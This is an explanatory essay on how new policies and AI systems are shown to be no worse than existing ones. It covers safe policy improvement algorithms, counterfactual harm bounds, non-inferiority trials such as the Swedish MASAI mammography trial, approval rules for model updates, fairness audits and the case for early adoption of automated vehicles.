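ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − estimated improvement

V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount on each later step, N is the threshold, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, 2 actions, a γ of 0.9, a δ of 5% and a threshold of 1,000 examples, the first term is about 6.6V. Two policies cannot differ by more than 2V, so a margin of 6.6V guarantees nothing. Reducing the first term to 0.1V would require a threshold of about 4.4 million examples. At realistic thresholds, the evidence for SPIBB therefore comes from experiments. Simão and colleagues report that SPIBB and a later variant were significantly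 more reliable than the other methods in a benchmark on randomly generated problems.

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced that variant in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. They replaced the threshold with a cap on total change, weighted by uncertainty, so the new policy can depart a little from the baseline even where examples are few. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so shifting a given share of patients to or from a treatment with 4 examples counts ten times as much toward the cap as it would for a treatment with 400. For policies that meet an extra condition, they also proved a limit on the loss in every state, which is closer to a test by group than a limit on the average loss is.

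### Who keeps the old treatment

Under SPIBB's rule, people whose cases are rare in the records keep their current treatment, along with whatever harm it does them. In the table, patients with the rare condition mostly stay on a worse drug, and the average still improves because everyone else has switched. The guarantee does not reveal this unintended lock-in. If 20 such patients arrive each year, the clinic will need about 13 years to collect 50 examples of drug B.

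Waiting for more data doesn't always help, because the rule counts how often each action was taken in each state. If the baseline never gives drug B to patients over 80, the count for drug B in that group stays at zero however many of those patients the clinic sees. The more consistently the baseline chooses one action in a state, the harder it is to change that choice using the baseline's own data.

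A good argument for keeping these patients on their current treatment is that four examples are too few to show that drug B is better for them, and switching them would amount to an experiment without their consent. But the lack of evidence doesn't show that their current treatment is acceptable, and it is a reason to gather more, for instance through a trial that enrols extra patients with the rare condition. A clinic could also merge the two conditions into one category to get more examples, but this could harm patients with the rare condition if the drugs affect them differently.

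Simão and colleagues address a further problem: the baseline may not be written down. Medical records, for example, may show what doctors decided without giving the rule they followed. Simão and colleagues estimate the baseline from how often each action was taken in each state, and they prove that the guarantee still holds, with a wider margin that narrows as records accumulate. For a state that never appears in the records, their estimate gives every action an equal chance. An entirely new kind of patient could therefore have their treatment chosen at random, which no doctor ever did. The guarantee can still hold because such states have little effect on the average result.

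### Abstaining when the evidence is weak

Newer methods don't rely on counts to decide where to fall back. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) lets a policy choose treatment, choose no treatment or abstain. Abstaining earns the average of the two expected outcomes plus a small bonus, which makes it worthwhile when the two are close. For example, if 62% of a group of patients recover with a treatment and 60% without it, treating them earns 0.62, while abstaining with a bonus of 0.05 earns 0.66.

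For safe policy improvement, the method works as follows:

1. Use part of the records to find the policy with the best estimated results and others that score nearly as well.
2. Build candidate policies that abstain wherever one of these others disagrees with the best one, and choose the candidate that scores highest with the bonus.
3. Replace every abstention with the baseline's decision.
4. Test the result on records kept aside, and adopt it only if the lower confidence limit on its improvement is above zero.
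5. If it fails, try again with a larger bonus, and keep the baseline if every attempt fails.

Repeated attempts raise the chance that a bad policy passes by luck, so the method makes each test stricter. With five bonuses and an overall error limit of 5%, each test has a limit of 1%.

Sawarni and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true value of every policy. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the method kept the rate of wrongly certified improvements at or below the 5% target. A simpler method that never abstained did better with 500 records or fewer, but with 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements more often, and larger ones, than the alternatives, which included two versions of high-confidence policy improvement.

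The 5% is the chance of adopting a policy that is worse on average, not the share of people it makes worse off. The policy can also make a rare group worse off without anyone noticing. If the algorithm can choose only among simple rules, such as a single age limit for everybody, the best rules may agree about a rare group only because they all fit the common groups. The policy then won't abstain for the rare group, and the final test checks only the average.

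### When the fallback is a contested rule

In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges deciding whether to release people awaiting trial see scores that classify each arrestee's risk of behaviour such as committing a new crime. The scores come from the Public Safety Assessment (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Such scores are controversial, partly because critics think that scores based on criminal records carry past inequalities in policing into new decisions. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) used data from a field experiment in the county to study whether a different scoring rule would be safe relative to the existing one.

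The existing rule is deterministic, so people with the same inputs always get the same score. The records therefore never show what would have happened if those people had received a different score, and importance sampling cannot estimate it. Evaluating any alternative rule requires extrapolating from people with other inputs. The method considers the range of results that the data and some assumptions allow, and departs from the existing rule only when doing so would be safe across that range.

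When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave a new violent crime a low enough weight relative to other outcomes, the method could safely improve on the existing rule by classifying arrestees as lower risk. The method kept the existing rule when they set that weight high.

When an algorithm falls back on the current rule, that is little evidence that the rule is better than the alternative. Suppose a lenient rule would release 40 more people than a strict one, and the data allow anywhere from 0 to 4 extra violent crimes. Each release counts as a gain of 1. If a violent crime counts as a loss of 5, the lenient rule is better even in the worst case, with a gain of 40 against a loss of 20. If a violent crime counts as a loss of 20, the worst case is a gain of 40 against a loss of 80, so a county with the strict rule would keep it. But on the same evidence, a county with the lenient rule would keep that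 one, because switching to the strict rule would detain 40 more people and might prevent no crimes.

The fallback is defensible if the alternative is to risk a change based on weak data. But "safe" here means only that the new rule is no worse than the old one by the chosen measure of harm. A critic who thinks the existing scores lead judges to detain too many people will not accept those scores as a safe default, and the method does not address that objection.

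### Why an average gain can hide individual harm

All these guarantees concern averages over a population or within a state. Even if we knew those averages exactly, we could not tell how many individuals a new policy makes worse off. Suppose 60% of people do well under the old policy and 70% under the new one. Each person does well under both policies, only the old one, only the new one, or neither, and the table gives three of the many ways to divide people among these four categories that match those percentages.

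| | Do well under both | Do well only under the old (harmed) | Do well only under the new (helped) | Do badly under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Independent results | 42% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Most harm | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

In each row the first two figures add up to 60%, and the first and third add up to 70%. To find the limits, let h be the share harmed. Everyone in h does well under the old policy, so h cannot exceed 60%. Everyone in h also does badly under the new one, so h cannot exceed 30%. The lower of these, 30%, is the upper bound. The lower bound is 0, because the new policy could help 10% of people and leave the rest as they were. In general,

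max(0, old − new) ≤ h ≤ min(old, 1 − new)

where "old" and "new" are the shares who do well under each policy.

A larger trial would not narrow this range, because each participant experiences only one policy. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) credit Nathan Kallus with proving in 2022 that the upper bound is sharp for people with the same recorded characteristics. This means that some population consistent with the data would reach the bound, so no analysis can lower it without further assumptions.

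Knowing more about people can lower the maximum share who could have been harmed. Suppose the success rate rises from 90% to 95% in half the population and from 30% to 45% in the other half. The averages are still 60% and 70%, but at most 5% of the first half and 30% of the second could have been harmed, so the overall maximum falls to 17.5%.

A treatment can have the same average benefit in two groups but harm people in only one of them. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, recall a much-debated example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It saves 28% of women and kills none, but it saves 49% of men and kills another 21% who would have lived without it. Mueller and Pearl needed a second, non-experimental dataset to find this difference, and Scauda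 and colleagues note that such exact figures can rarely be obtained.

### Putting a limit on the share harmed

Three articles from 2026 make individual harm, in the counterfactual sense defined earlier, part of the learning problem. Jin and Egami's conformal policy learning caps at α the probability that a new person is both treated and worse off than they would have been without treatment. It frames each decision as a statistical test of whether treatment would harm that person.

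Although no record shows harm directly, some records rule it out. A treated participant who did well was not harmed, and an untreated participant who did badly could not have done worse with treatment. The possible cases of harm are the treated participants who did badly and the untreated ones who did well. In the version that aims for the best average outcome, the method ranks people by their predicted gain divided by their highest possible chance of harm. It then takes a separate set of participants, the calibration set, and counts the possible cases of harm that rank at least as high as the new person. In a balanced trial, the test result is

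p = (1 + number of such cases) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

The new person receives the treatment only if p is no greater than α and the predicted gain is positive. With 999 people in the calibration set and α set to 2.5%, someone with 19 such cases has a p of 2% and receives the treatment, while someone with 30 has a p of 3.1% and does not.

The guarantee assumes that outcomes are either good or bad, that the new person comes from the same population as the participants, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. In a randomised trial with known treatment probabilities, it then holds for any sample size, even if the predictions are poor. With non-experimental data, the recorded characteristics must also capture everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. The guarantee then holds only approximately in large samples, and only if either the model of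 who got treated or the model of outcomes is right. When Jin and Egami deliberately made both models wrong in simulations, harm moderately exceeded the limit.

They applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Success meant a belief score below 50 afterwards. The table gives the results for the 667 participants set aside for testing, with a harm limit of 2.5%.

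| Rule | People treated | Estimated harm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal, for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, for the most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

The limit lowered the success rate by about two percentage points. The harm figures are cautious estimates of the most harm that could have occurred, and each is uncertain by about one percentage point. The experiment therefore does not firmly establish that treating everyone would have exceeded the limit.

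The limit also applies to the whole population, not just to those who receive the treatment. If only 10% of people are treated, a 2.5% limit allows harm to a quarter of them. Jin and Egami suggest that where fairness matters, users can enforce the limit within each subgroup by using only that subgroup's calibration data. But p can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration records. At a limit of 2.5%, nobody in a subgroup with fewer than 39 records would receive the treatment, however much it might help them, so rare groups would again be locked into the current policy.

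Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty for harm, as Richens and colleagues did, but apply it to sequences of decisions. The penalty is a chosen weight times the probability of harm relative to a reference action. They illustrate the trade-off with four hypothetical patients who each choose twice between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is the worse option in half the cases. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives 29 and halves the rate of harm.

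To calculate the probability of harm, Li and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome. They must also assume a value for the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions, which no data can reveal. If a treatment raises the average outcome by 1 unit, and outcomes with and without it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, their formula implies that it harms 36% of people at a correlation of 0, 31% at 0.5, 13% at 0.9 and nobody at 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for the correlation.

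They tested the method on records of HIV treatment for 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. A policy that ignored harm achieved an average outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 0.268. Depending on the penalty and the assumed correlation, the new method cut the harm rate by more than half, to between 0.065 and 0.130, and lowered the average outcome by 6% to 19%, to between 4.90 and 5.70. The treatment decisions in the records did worst, with an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383. Their harm rate could be above zero because harm was measured against one fixed drug combination, not against what patients had actually received. The harm rate for the policy that ignored harm is the same under every assumed correlation, although the formula would normally give different rates. This suggests that the evaluation used a single correlation throughout, in which case the range of results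 understates the uncertainty.

Scauda and colleagues start from the treatment each person receives now, so of the three methods, theirs most closely matches the case of replacing an existing policy. They look for the policy change with the best average outcome, subject to a limit on its worst-case harm. They assume that the distribution of outcomes under each treatment is already known, and that treatment assignment under both the current and new policies depends on nothing relevant beyond the recorded characteristics.

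Scauda and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are simply good or bad, the best change has two features. First, people who switch treatments should go directly to the best one for their group, skipping any intermediate treatment, which the researchers call leapfrogging. Second, people should switch in order of a priority score, the gain from the switch divided by the worst-case harm. For outcomes with more than two values, the proof also requires the best treatment to be at least as good as every other across the whole range of outcomes, not only on average.

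Their numerical example has two groups and three treatments, numbered 0 to 2. Treatment 1 is best for the first group and treatment 2 for the second.

| Group and current treatment | Success now | Success after the move | Worst-case harm | Priority score | Score if outcomes are not negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 15% | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| First group, treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 20% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
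| Second group, treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 5% | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| Second group, treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 5% | 6.0 | 9.2 |

The second group shows why leapfrogging works. Moving its members from treatment 0 to treatment 1 would gain 10 percentage points and might harm 35% of them. Moving them straight to treatment 2 gains 40 points and can harm at most 5%.

The priority scores reverse the order that the gains alone would give. Members of the first group on treatment 0 have the most to gain and the lowest chance of success now, but they come third, behind people whose treatment already works 65% of the time. If outcomes under different treatments are not negatively correlated, these members of the first group move up to second. The order does not put the worst-off first in this example, although Scauda and colleagues see a formal similarity between their ordering and John Rawls's principle of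 giving priority to the worst-off.

Suppose a population of 1,000 is spread equally over the six combinations of group and treatment, and the change may harm at most 20 people. Everyone in the second group can move to treatment 2, which uses up about 17 of the 20. The remainder is enough to move only about 13% of the first group's members on treatment 0, and none of those on treatment 2. Moving everyone could have harmed up to 75 people, so the limit protects at most 55 people from harm. It also results in about 147 fewer successes, even after subtracting anyone the moves would have harmed. These lost successes do not count towards the limit, because the people who miss out are no worse off than before.

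## Controlled trials and update tests against an existing system

Old records only allow an estimate of how a new policy would perform. A controlled trial runs the old and new policies side by side and assigns people to them at random. Medical researchers have long used such trials to check that a cheaper or less burdensome treatment is no worse than the standard one, and some now test AI in the same way.

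### What "non-inferior" means

Researchers who run a non-inferiority trial start from the assumption that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least the margin δ. They then see whether the data can rule that out:

assumption to reject: R(new) − R(baseline) ≥ δ

Researchers estimate the difference in harm and calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the whole interval lies below the margin δ, they call the new treatment non-inferior. This puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. In an ordinary trial, researchers start by assuming no difference, and a trial with few participants will often fail to find one even if the new treatment is worse. In a non-inferiority trial, a small sample gives a wide interval, so the new treatment usually fails the test.

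Some trials state the margin as a ratio. With a margin of 20%, the new treatment's rate of harm may be up to 1.2 times the old one's.

| Confidence interval for the ratio of harm, new to old | Result with a 20% margin |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | Non-inferior, and better |
| 0.65 to 1.18 | Non-inferior, and possibly better or worse |
| 1.02 to 1.18 | Non-inferior, although worse |
| 0.90 to 1.30 | Non-inferiority not established |

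In the third row, the data show that the new treatment does more harm, and it still passes.

Researchers accept a possible loss because the new treatment has some other advantage. *Mammographic surveillance in breast cancer patients aged 50 years or older* summarises Mammo-50, a British trial that involved no AI. The trial randomly assigned 5,235 women who had had breast cancer surgery to yearly or less frequent mammograms. Five years later, 98% of each group had survived breast cancer, and less frequent mammograms met the trial's 3% margin for being no worse. If that means three percentage points, the margin allowed survival to fall to 95%, which would have raised deaths from 2% to 5%. At least the women who faced this possible risk were also spared the extra mammograms.

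### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested AI in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this double reading or to AI-supported reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more, but radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for further tests. The same sixteen radiologists worked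 in both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose which group's images to read. The radiologists knew which group's images they were reading, but the women did not know their group.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are cancers the radiologists missed, and others are new and fast-growing. Interval cancers are rare, so the researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to test for non-inferiority with a 20% margin. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). The table combines this result with the earlier findings.

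| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. The confidence interval corresponds to a range from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more, based on the rate under double reading.

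The trial therefore does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although some commentators have treated the 12% fall as an established result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the fall a clinically relevant improvement. Gommers and her co-authors were more careful, saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority", as quoted in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026).

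The evidence on detection and workload is stronger. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. But finding more cancers does not necessarily prevent more harm. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, going by the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups were almost the same size, so random assignment should have given them similar numbers of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, the other 65 or so are probably cancers that double reading would have found in a later round, or ones that would never have caused illness. Treating cancers that would never have caused illness is a harm, yet finding them raises the measured sensitivity.

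Hernström and colleagues give some reason to think that most of the extra cancers mattered. They were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive type of early cancer did not increase. Finding such tumours sooner may allow milder treatment. However, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that none of the trial's three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the research team plans to study the next screening round.

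The margin's justification also differed from the one in Mammo-50. Here the immediate benefit was saving radiologists' time, while any rise in interval cancers would have harmed the women screened. These women may benefit indirectly, because many countries are short of breast radiologists, but that depends on how hospitals use the time saved.

### What the subgroups show

Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Hall reports that sensitivity rose from 60% to 71.1% for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see. This is some evidence that the improvement was not limited to women whose cancers are easy to find.

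Other subgroup results are less favourable. AI-supported screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to spot on a mammogram, compared with 40 under double reading. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23, so this may be chance, although a smaller Spanish study had a similar result. The false-alarm rate was higher with AI among women aged 60 and over. Since the overall rates were nearly equal, the rate among younger women must have been about the same or lower with AI. If the difference is real, AI shifted a small number of false alarms from younger women to older ones, which the overall rates don't show.

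The choice of measure also matters within subgroups. AI-supported screening found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 under double reading, but Allegretto reports almost the same sensitivity for these cancers, 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it.

The trial cannot show how ethnic groups fared, because Swedish clinics do not routinely record ethnicity. Up to 35% of the women in the target population have an immigrant background. Even with ethnicity records, the trial would have been too small to test every group. If a group made up a tenth of the participants and had the same results as everyone else, the confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate with AI support to its rate without would run from roughly 0.34 to 2.3, which would not rule out a doubling. The trial also cannot identify which women were worse off with AI support,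 since nobody knows which of the roughly 82 interval cancers in that group two radiologists would have caught.

### How small permitted losses build up

The main result of the MASAI trial came almost five years after the trial began, and by then the software had changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, down from 45.0%. The update therefore improved the scores mainly for cancers that radiologists had already found.

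Developers cannot run a five-year trial for every update, so they use quicker tests, often against the version now in use. Small losses can then accumulate. Suppose a system detects 90% of cancers, and each update is allowed to detect up to two percentage points fewer than its predecessor. Five updates can each lose two points and pass, lowering detection to 80% and doubling the share of missed cancers from 10% to 20%. If evaluators compare every update with the original instead, the second one fails because its 86% detection rate is below the 88% minimum.

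Comparing every update with the original version also has a drawback. If the first update raises detection to 95%, the second can drop to 88% and still pass. Comparing each update with every previously approved version prevents both problems, because the second update must then reach at least 93%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated these rules. A new version had to be better than its reference on either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) and no more than five points worse on the other. In one scenario, each version the developer proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated, so two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The table gives the average sensitivity of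 the last approved version in three scenarios.

| Approval rule | Versions slowly get worse | Versions improve, then rise and fall | Same model retrained on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

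In the first scenario, the rule that compared each update only with the last version required an improvement on one measure but still allowed creep, with sensitivity falling by about seven points. In the second, the rule that compared each update with the original allowed earlier gains to be lost. Comparing updates with all approved versions worked well in all three scenarios. That rule also limited the expected number of bad approvals over a period. Without such a limit, if each of 20 unacceptable versions had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

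The last column shows the loss from refusing all updates. Testing updates first also lowered average sensitivity over the whole period, which was 82.5% under the rule that used all approved versions and 92.2% when every update went through untested. This comparison favours accepting updates untested because nearly all the proposals in this scenario were good.

These results assume a stable population. When conditions kept changing which version was best, the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original model would have achieved 77.3%. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

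### Planned changes and newer tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" medical algorithms, and changing one could require a new review. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) argues that the cost of approval made updates rare and kept obsolete systems in use too long. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found only six FDA-authorised AI devices whose makers had updated the model by retraining it.

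In December 2024 the FDA issued final recommendations on "predetermined change control plans". In its first application, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends and how it will make and test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. This removes an obstacle to improvement, but it could also let performance creep downward over successive updates, depending on which version each plan uses as the reference. A later section covers the separate problem of chains of approvals, in which one device serves as the baseline for the next.

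Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, objects that some existing methods only guarantee results close to those of the best available sequence of model versions, which "could be arbitrarily poor". Her method can also abstain and leave the case to someone else, for a fixed penalty. It keeps the average loss below that penalty plus a margin, if conditions do not change too fast and the correct answers become known. This is an absolute criterion, because the limit does not rise when the available models are bad.

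Developers can also mistake a lucky test score for an improvement. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied the common practice of trying many changes on a set of test data and adopting the best one if it beats the current model. The best score is partly luck, because developers use the same data to select the change and to evaluate it. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates adopted this way did not improve performance on held-out data. When the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

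The proposed gate uses one part of the data to choose an update and another to test it. It accepts the update only if the lower end of the estimated gain exceeds a minimum, so the margin is a required improvement rather than a permitted loss. The gate cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. The average gain per accepted update also rose, but that average excludes any real improvements the gate rejected.

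Another option is to adopt an update only where tests support it. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that repairs computer programs and rewrites its own instructions as it learns. Instructions learned from one kind of task could make the agent worse at others. Applying one learned rule everywhere gave an average score of 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent that never changed. Applying the rule only to the kind of task it came from raised the score to 0.816. A hospital could similarly use a new version of an AI system only for groups of patients in which it has proved better. Groups with too little data would keep the old version, as with the algorithms that fall back on current policy.

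### When a better version breaks correct answers

A more accurate version can still produce many negative flips, as the Qwen and Mistral updates showed. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the bounds given earlier for individual harm allow negative flips in anywhere from 0% to 8% of all cases.

Negative flips can affect answers that the old model gave with high confidence. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), they are most likely when an update adds new categories. The existing categories then have less room between them, so a small shift in a boundary can change an answer. Negative flips are a particular problem for people who have learned when to trust the old version.

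A patient in a medical trial can receive only one treatment, but two versions of a model can process the same image. Where evaluators know the right answer, they can therefore directly count negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu divide the number of flips by the number of cases the old version got right. Flips in 8% of all cases thus give a rate of about 8.9%, because the old version was right in only 90% of cases. But a count of model errors does not show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

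### Fairness audits after updates

Evaluators could also check whether an update widens the gap between groups. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare the updated model with the unchanged original on the same cases in each period:

change in disparity = average over periods of (|gap under the updated model| − |gap under the original|)

A negative result means that the average gap is smaller than it would have been without the updates. Because each version is compared with the same original, a gap that widens slightly with each update will eventually show up. But the gap can shrink without anyone being better off. Suppose the original detects a disease in 90% of patients in group A and 80% in group B, and the updated model detects it in 84% and 80%. The gap falls from ten points to four because group A does worse, and group B gains nothing. Ceross and Zhu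 therefore call for separate results for each group.

Their simulations also show that an audit can easily mislead. Random error makes a small gap look larger on average, because the formula counts a gap in either direction as positive. In one example, the gap grows from zero in the original model to five points in the updated one, but the expected estimate of the increase is only about three points. Averaging over more periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this bias.

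The way auditors calculate the confidence interval also affects their conclusions. In 2,000 simulated audits with a margin of half a percentage point, one standard method gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the rest undecided. A second method, which used the same data and intervals of the same width but placed them differently, gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 that wrongly declared a reduction in disparity. An organisation that wants a clear answer has a reason to prefer the second method, even though its conclusions are less reliable.

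An audit can take months, and the owner may want to change the model in the meantime. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose an auditor that looks for updates that leave the audited property unchanged, so the owner can improve the model without invalidating the audit. They mainly study the difference between two groups in the rate of positive decisions, such as loan approvals. If the audit found a gap of 20 points, an update that keeps the gap at 20 points preserves the property. The method can maintain an acceptable level of fairness, but someone must first decide whether the existing level is acceptable.

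### Randomisation and a poor incumbent

A randomised trial solves one of the hardest problems with baselines, because its control group provides a direct estimate of what would have happened without the new system. If screening improves for other reasons during the trial, both groups benefit, so the improvement doesn't count as an effect of the new system.

A trial also tests people and software together. Sánchez describes one in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, while doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so an evaluator who tested only the model would have greatly overestimated how much it helped those doctors.

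Randomisation does not show whether the control group received good care. MASAI had a demanding baseline, in which two radiologists read every image. Two trials of AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, had very different baselines. In one, doctors found adenomas in 40.4% of patients without AI and 54.8% with it. In the other, the figures were 20.3% and 29.1%. AI clearly helped in both, yet the assisted doctors in the second trial found adenomas less often than the unassisted doctors in the first. The patients may have differed, so this does not prove that care was worse in the second trial, but it shows that a system can substantially outperform its control group and still fall short of results elsewhere.

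If the margin is set as a ratio, a poor existing process is even easier to match. A 20% margin allows 0.4 extra harms per 1,000 people when the existing process has 2, and 2 extra when it has 10. Using AI can also worsen the baseline. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, the rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. A single before-and-after study cannot establish the cause. But if reliance on AI does weaken doctors' skills, a later system tested against unassisted doctors would face a lower standard than the first.

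One remedy is to add a minimum level of accuracy. Feng and colleagues note that evaluators can set one for each subgroup. If a regulator required doctors to find adenomas in at least 35% of patients, the AI in the second trial would fail, even though it raised the detection rate by almost nine points. Unless the hospital had something better to offer, enforcing the minimum would leave its patients with the old rate of 20.3%.

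## Automated vehicles compared with human drivers

Researchers can't randomly assign pedestrians to encounter driverless cars or human drivers, so most evidence about automated vehicles comes from crash records. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes an official who put American road deaths at 35,200 in one year in the mid-2010s. Because human driving is so deadly, waiting for a better automated car also leads to deaths, which makes driving one of the best cases for a relative criterion.

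### The cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled what would happen if regulators kept automated cars off the roads until they were nearly perfect. Their report, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, compared 500 scenarios that differed in how the cars were introduced, adopted and improved. A permissive policy allowed cars on the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while stricter policies waited until they were 75% or 90% safer.

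Kalra and Groves found that the permissive policy saved more lives in the short term under "nearly all conditions" and in the long term under every combination of conditions they explored, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

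Automated cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers save lives as soon as they replace them, and cars that reach the road earlier can also improve earlier. Suppose human drivers would kill 30,000 people a year if they did all the driving, and automated cars would do one-fifth of it instead. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 600 deaths a year, so waiting ten years to introduce them would lead to 6,000 more deaths, even if the cars never improved during that time. If early use made the cars 75% safer after five years instead of ten, they would then prevent 4,500 deaths a year, and the early start would save 25,500 lives over the decade.

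An early start can also lead to more deaths overall. If a serious crash led to a ban after three years, the cars would have saved 1,800 lives by then. If the ban then delayed the better cars until more than about five months after a cautious regulator would have allowed them, the delay would cause more deaths than the early start had prevented.

Two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down automated-driving programmes, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023, a car from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

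Events since 2017 haven't really tested the permissive policy. Most of the evidence concerns the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is less than a hundredth of 1% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is closer to the standard of RAND's stricter policies than to the 10% improvement the permissive policy requires.

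Waymo's figures also show little sign so far that the cars' advantage grows with experience. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% over the first 170.7 million miles and, by subtraction, about 83% over the 100 million miles added in the next two quarters of data. Waymo was expanding at the time, which may have hidden some improvement. But RAND's argument doesn't depend entirely on learning, since in the example above a ten-year wait leads to 6,000 more deaths even if the cars don't improve with experience.

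### Average drivers and careful drivers

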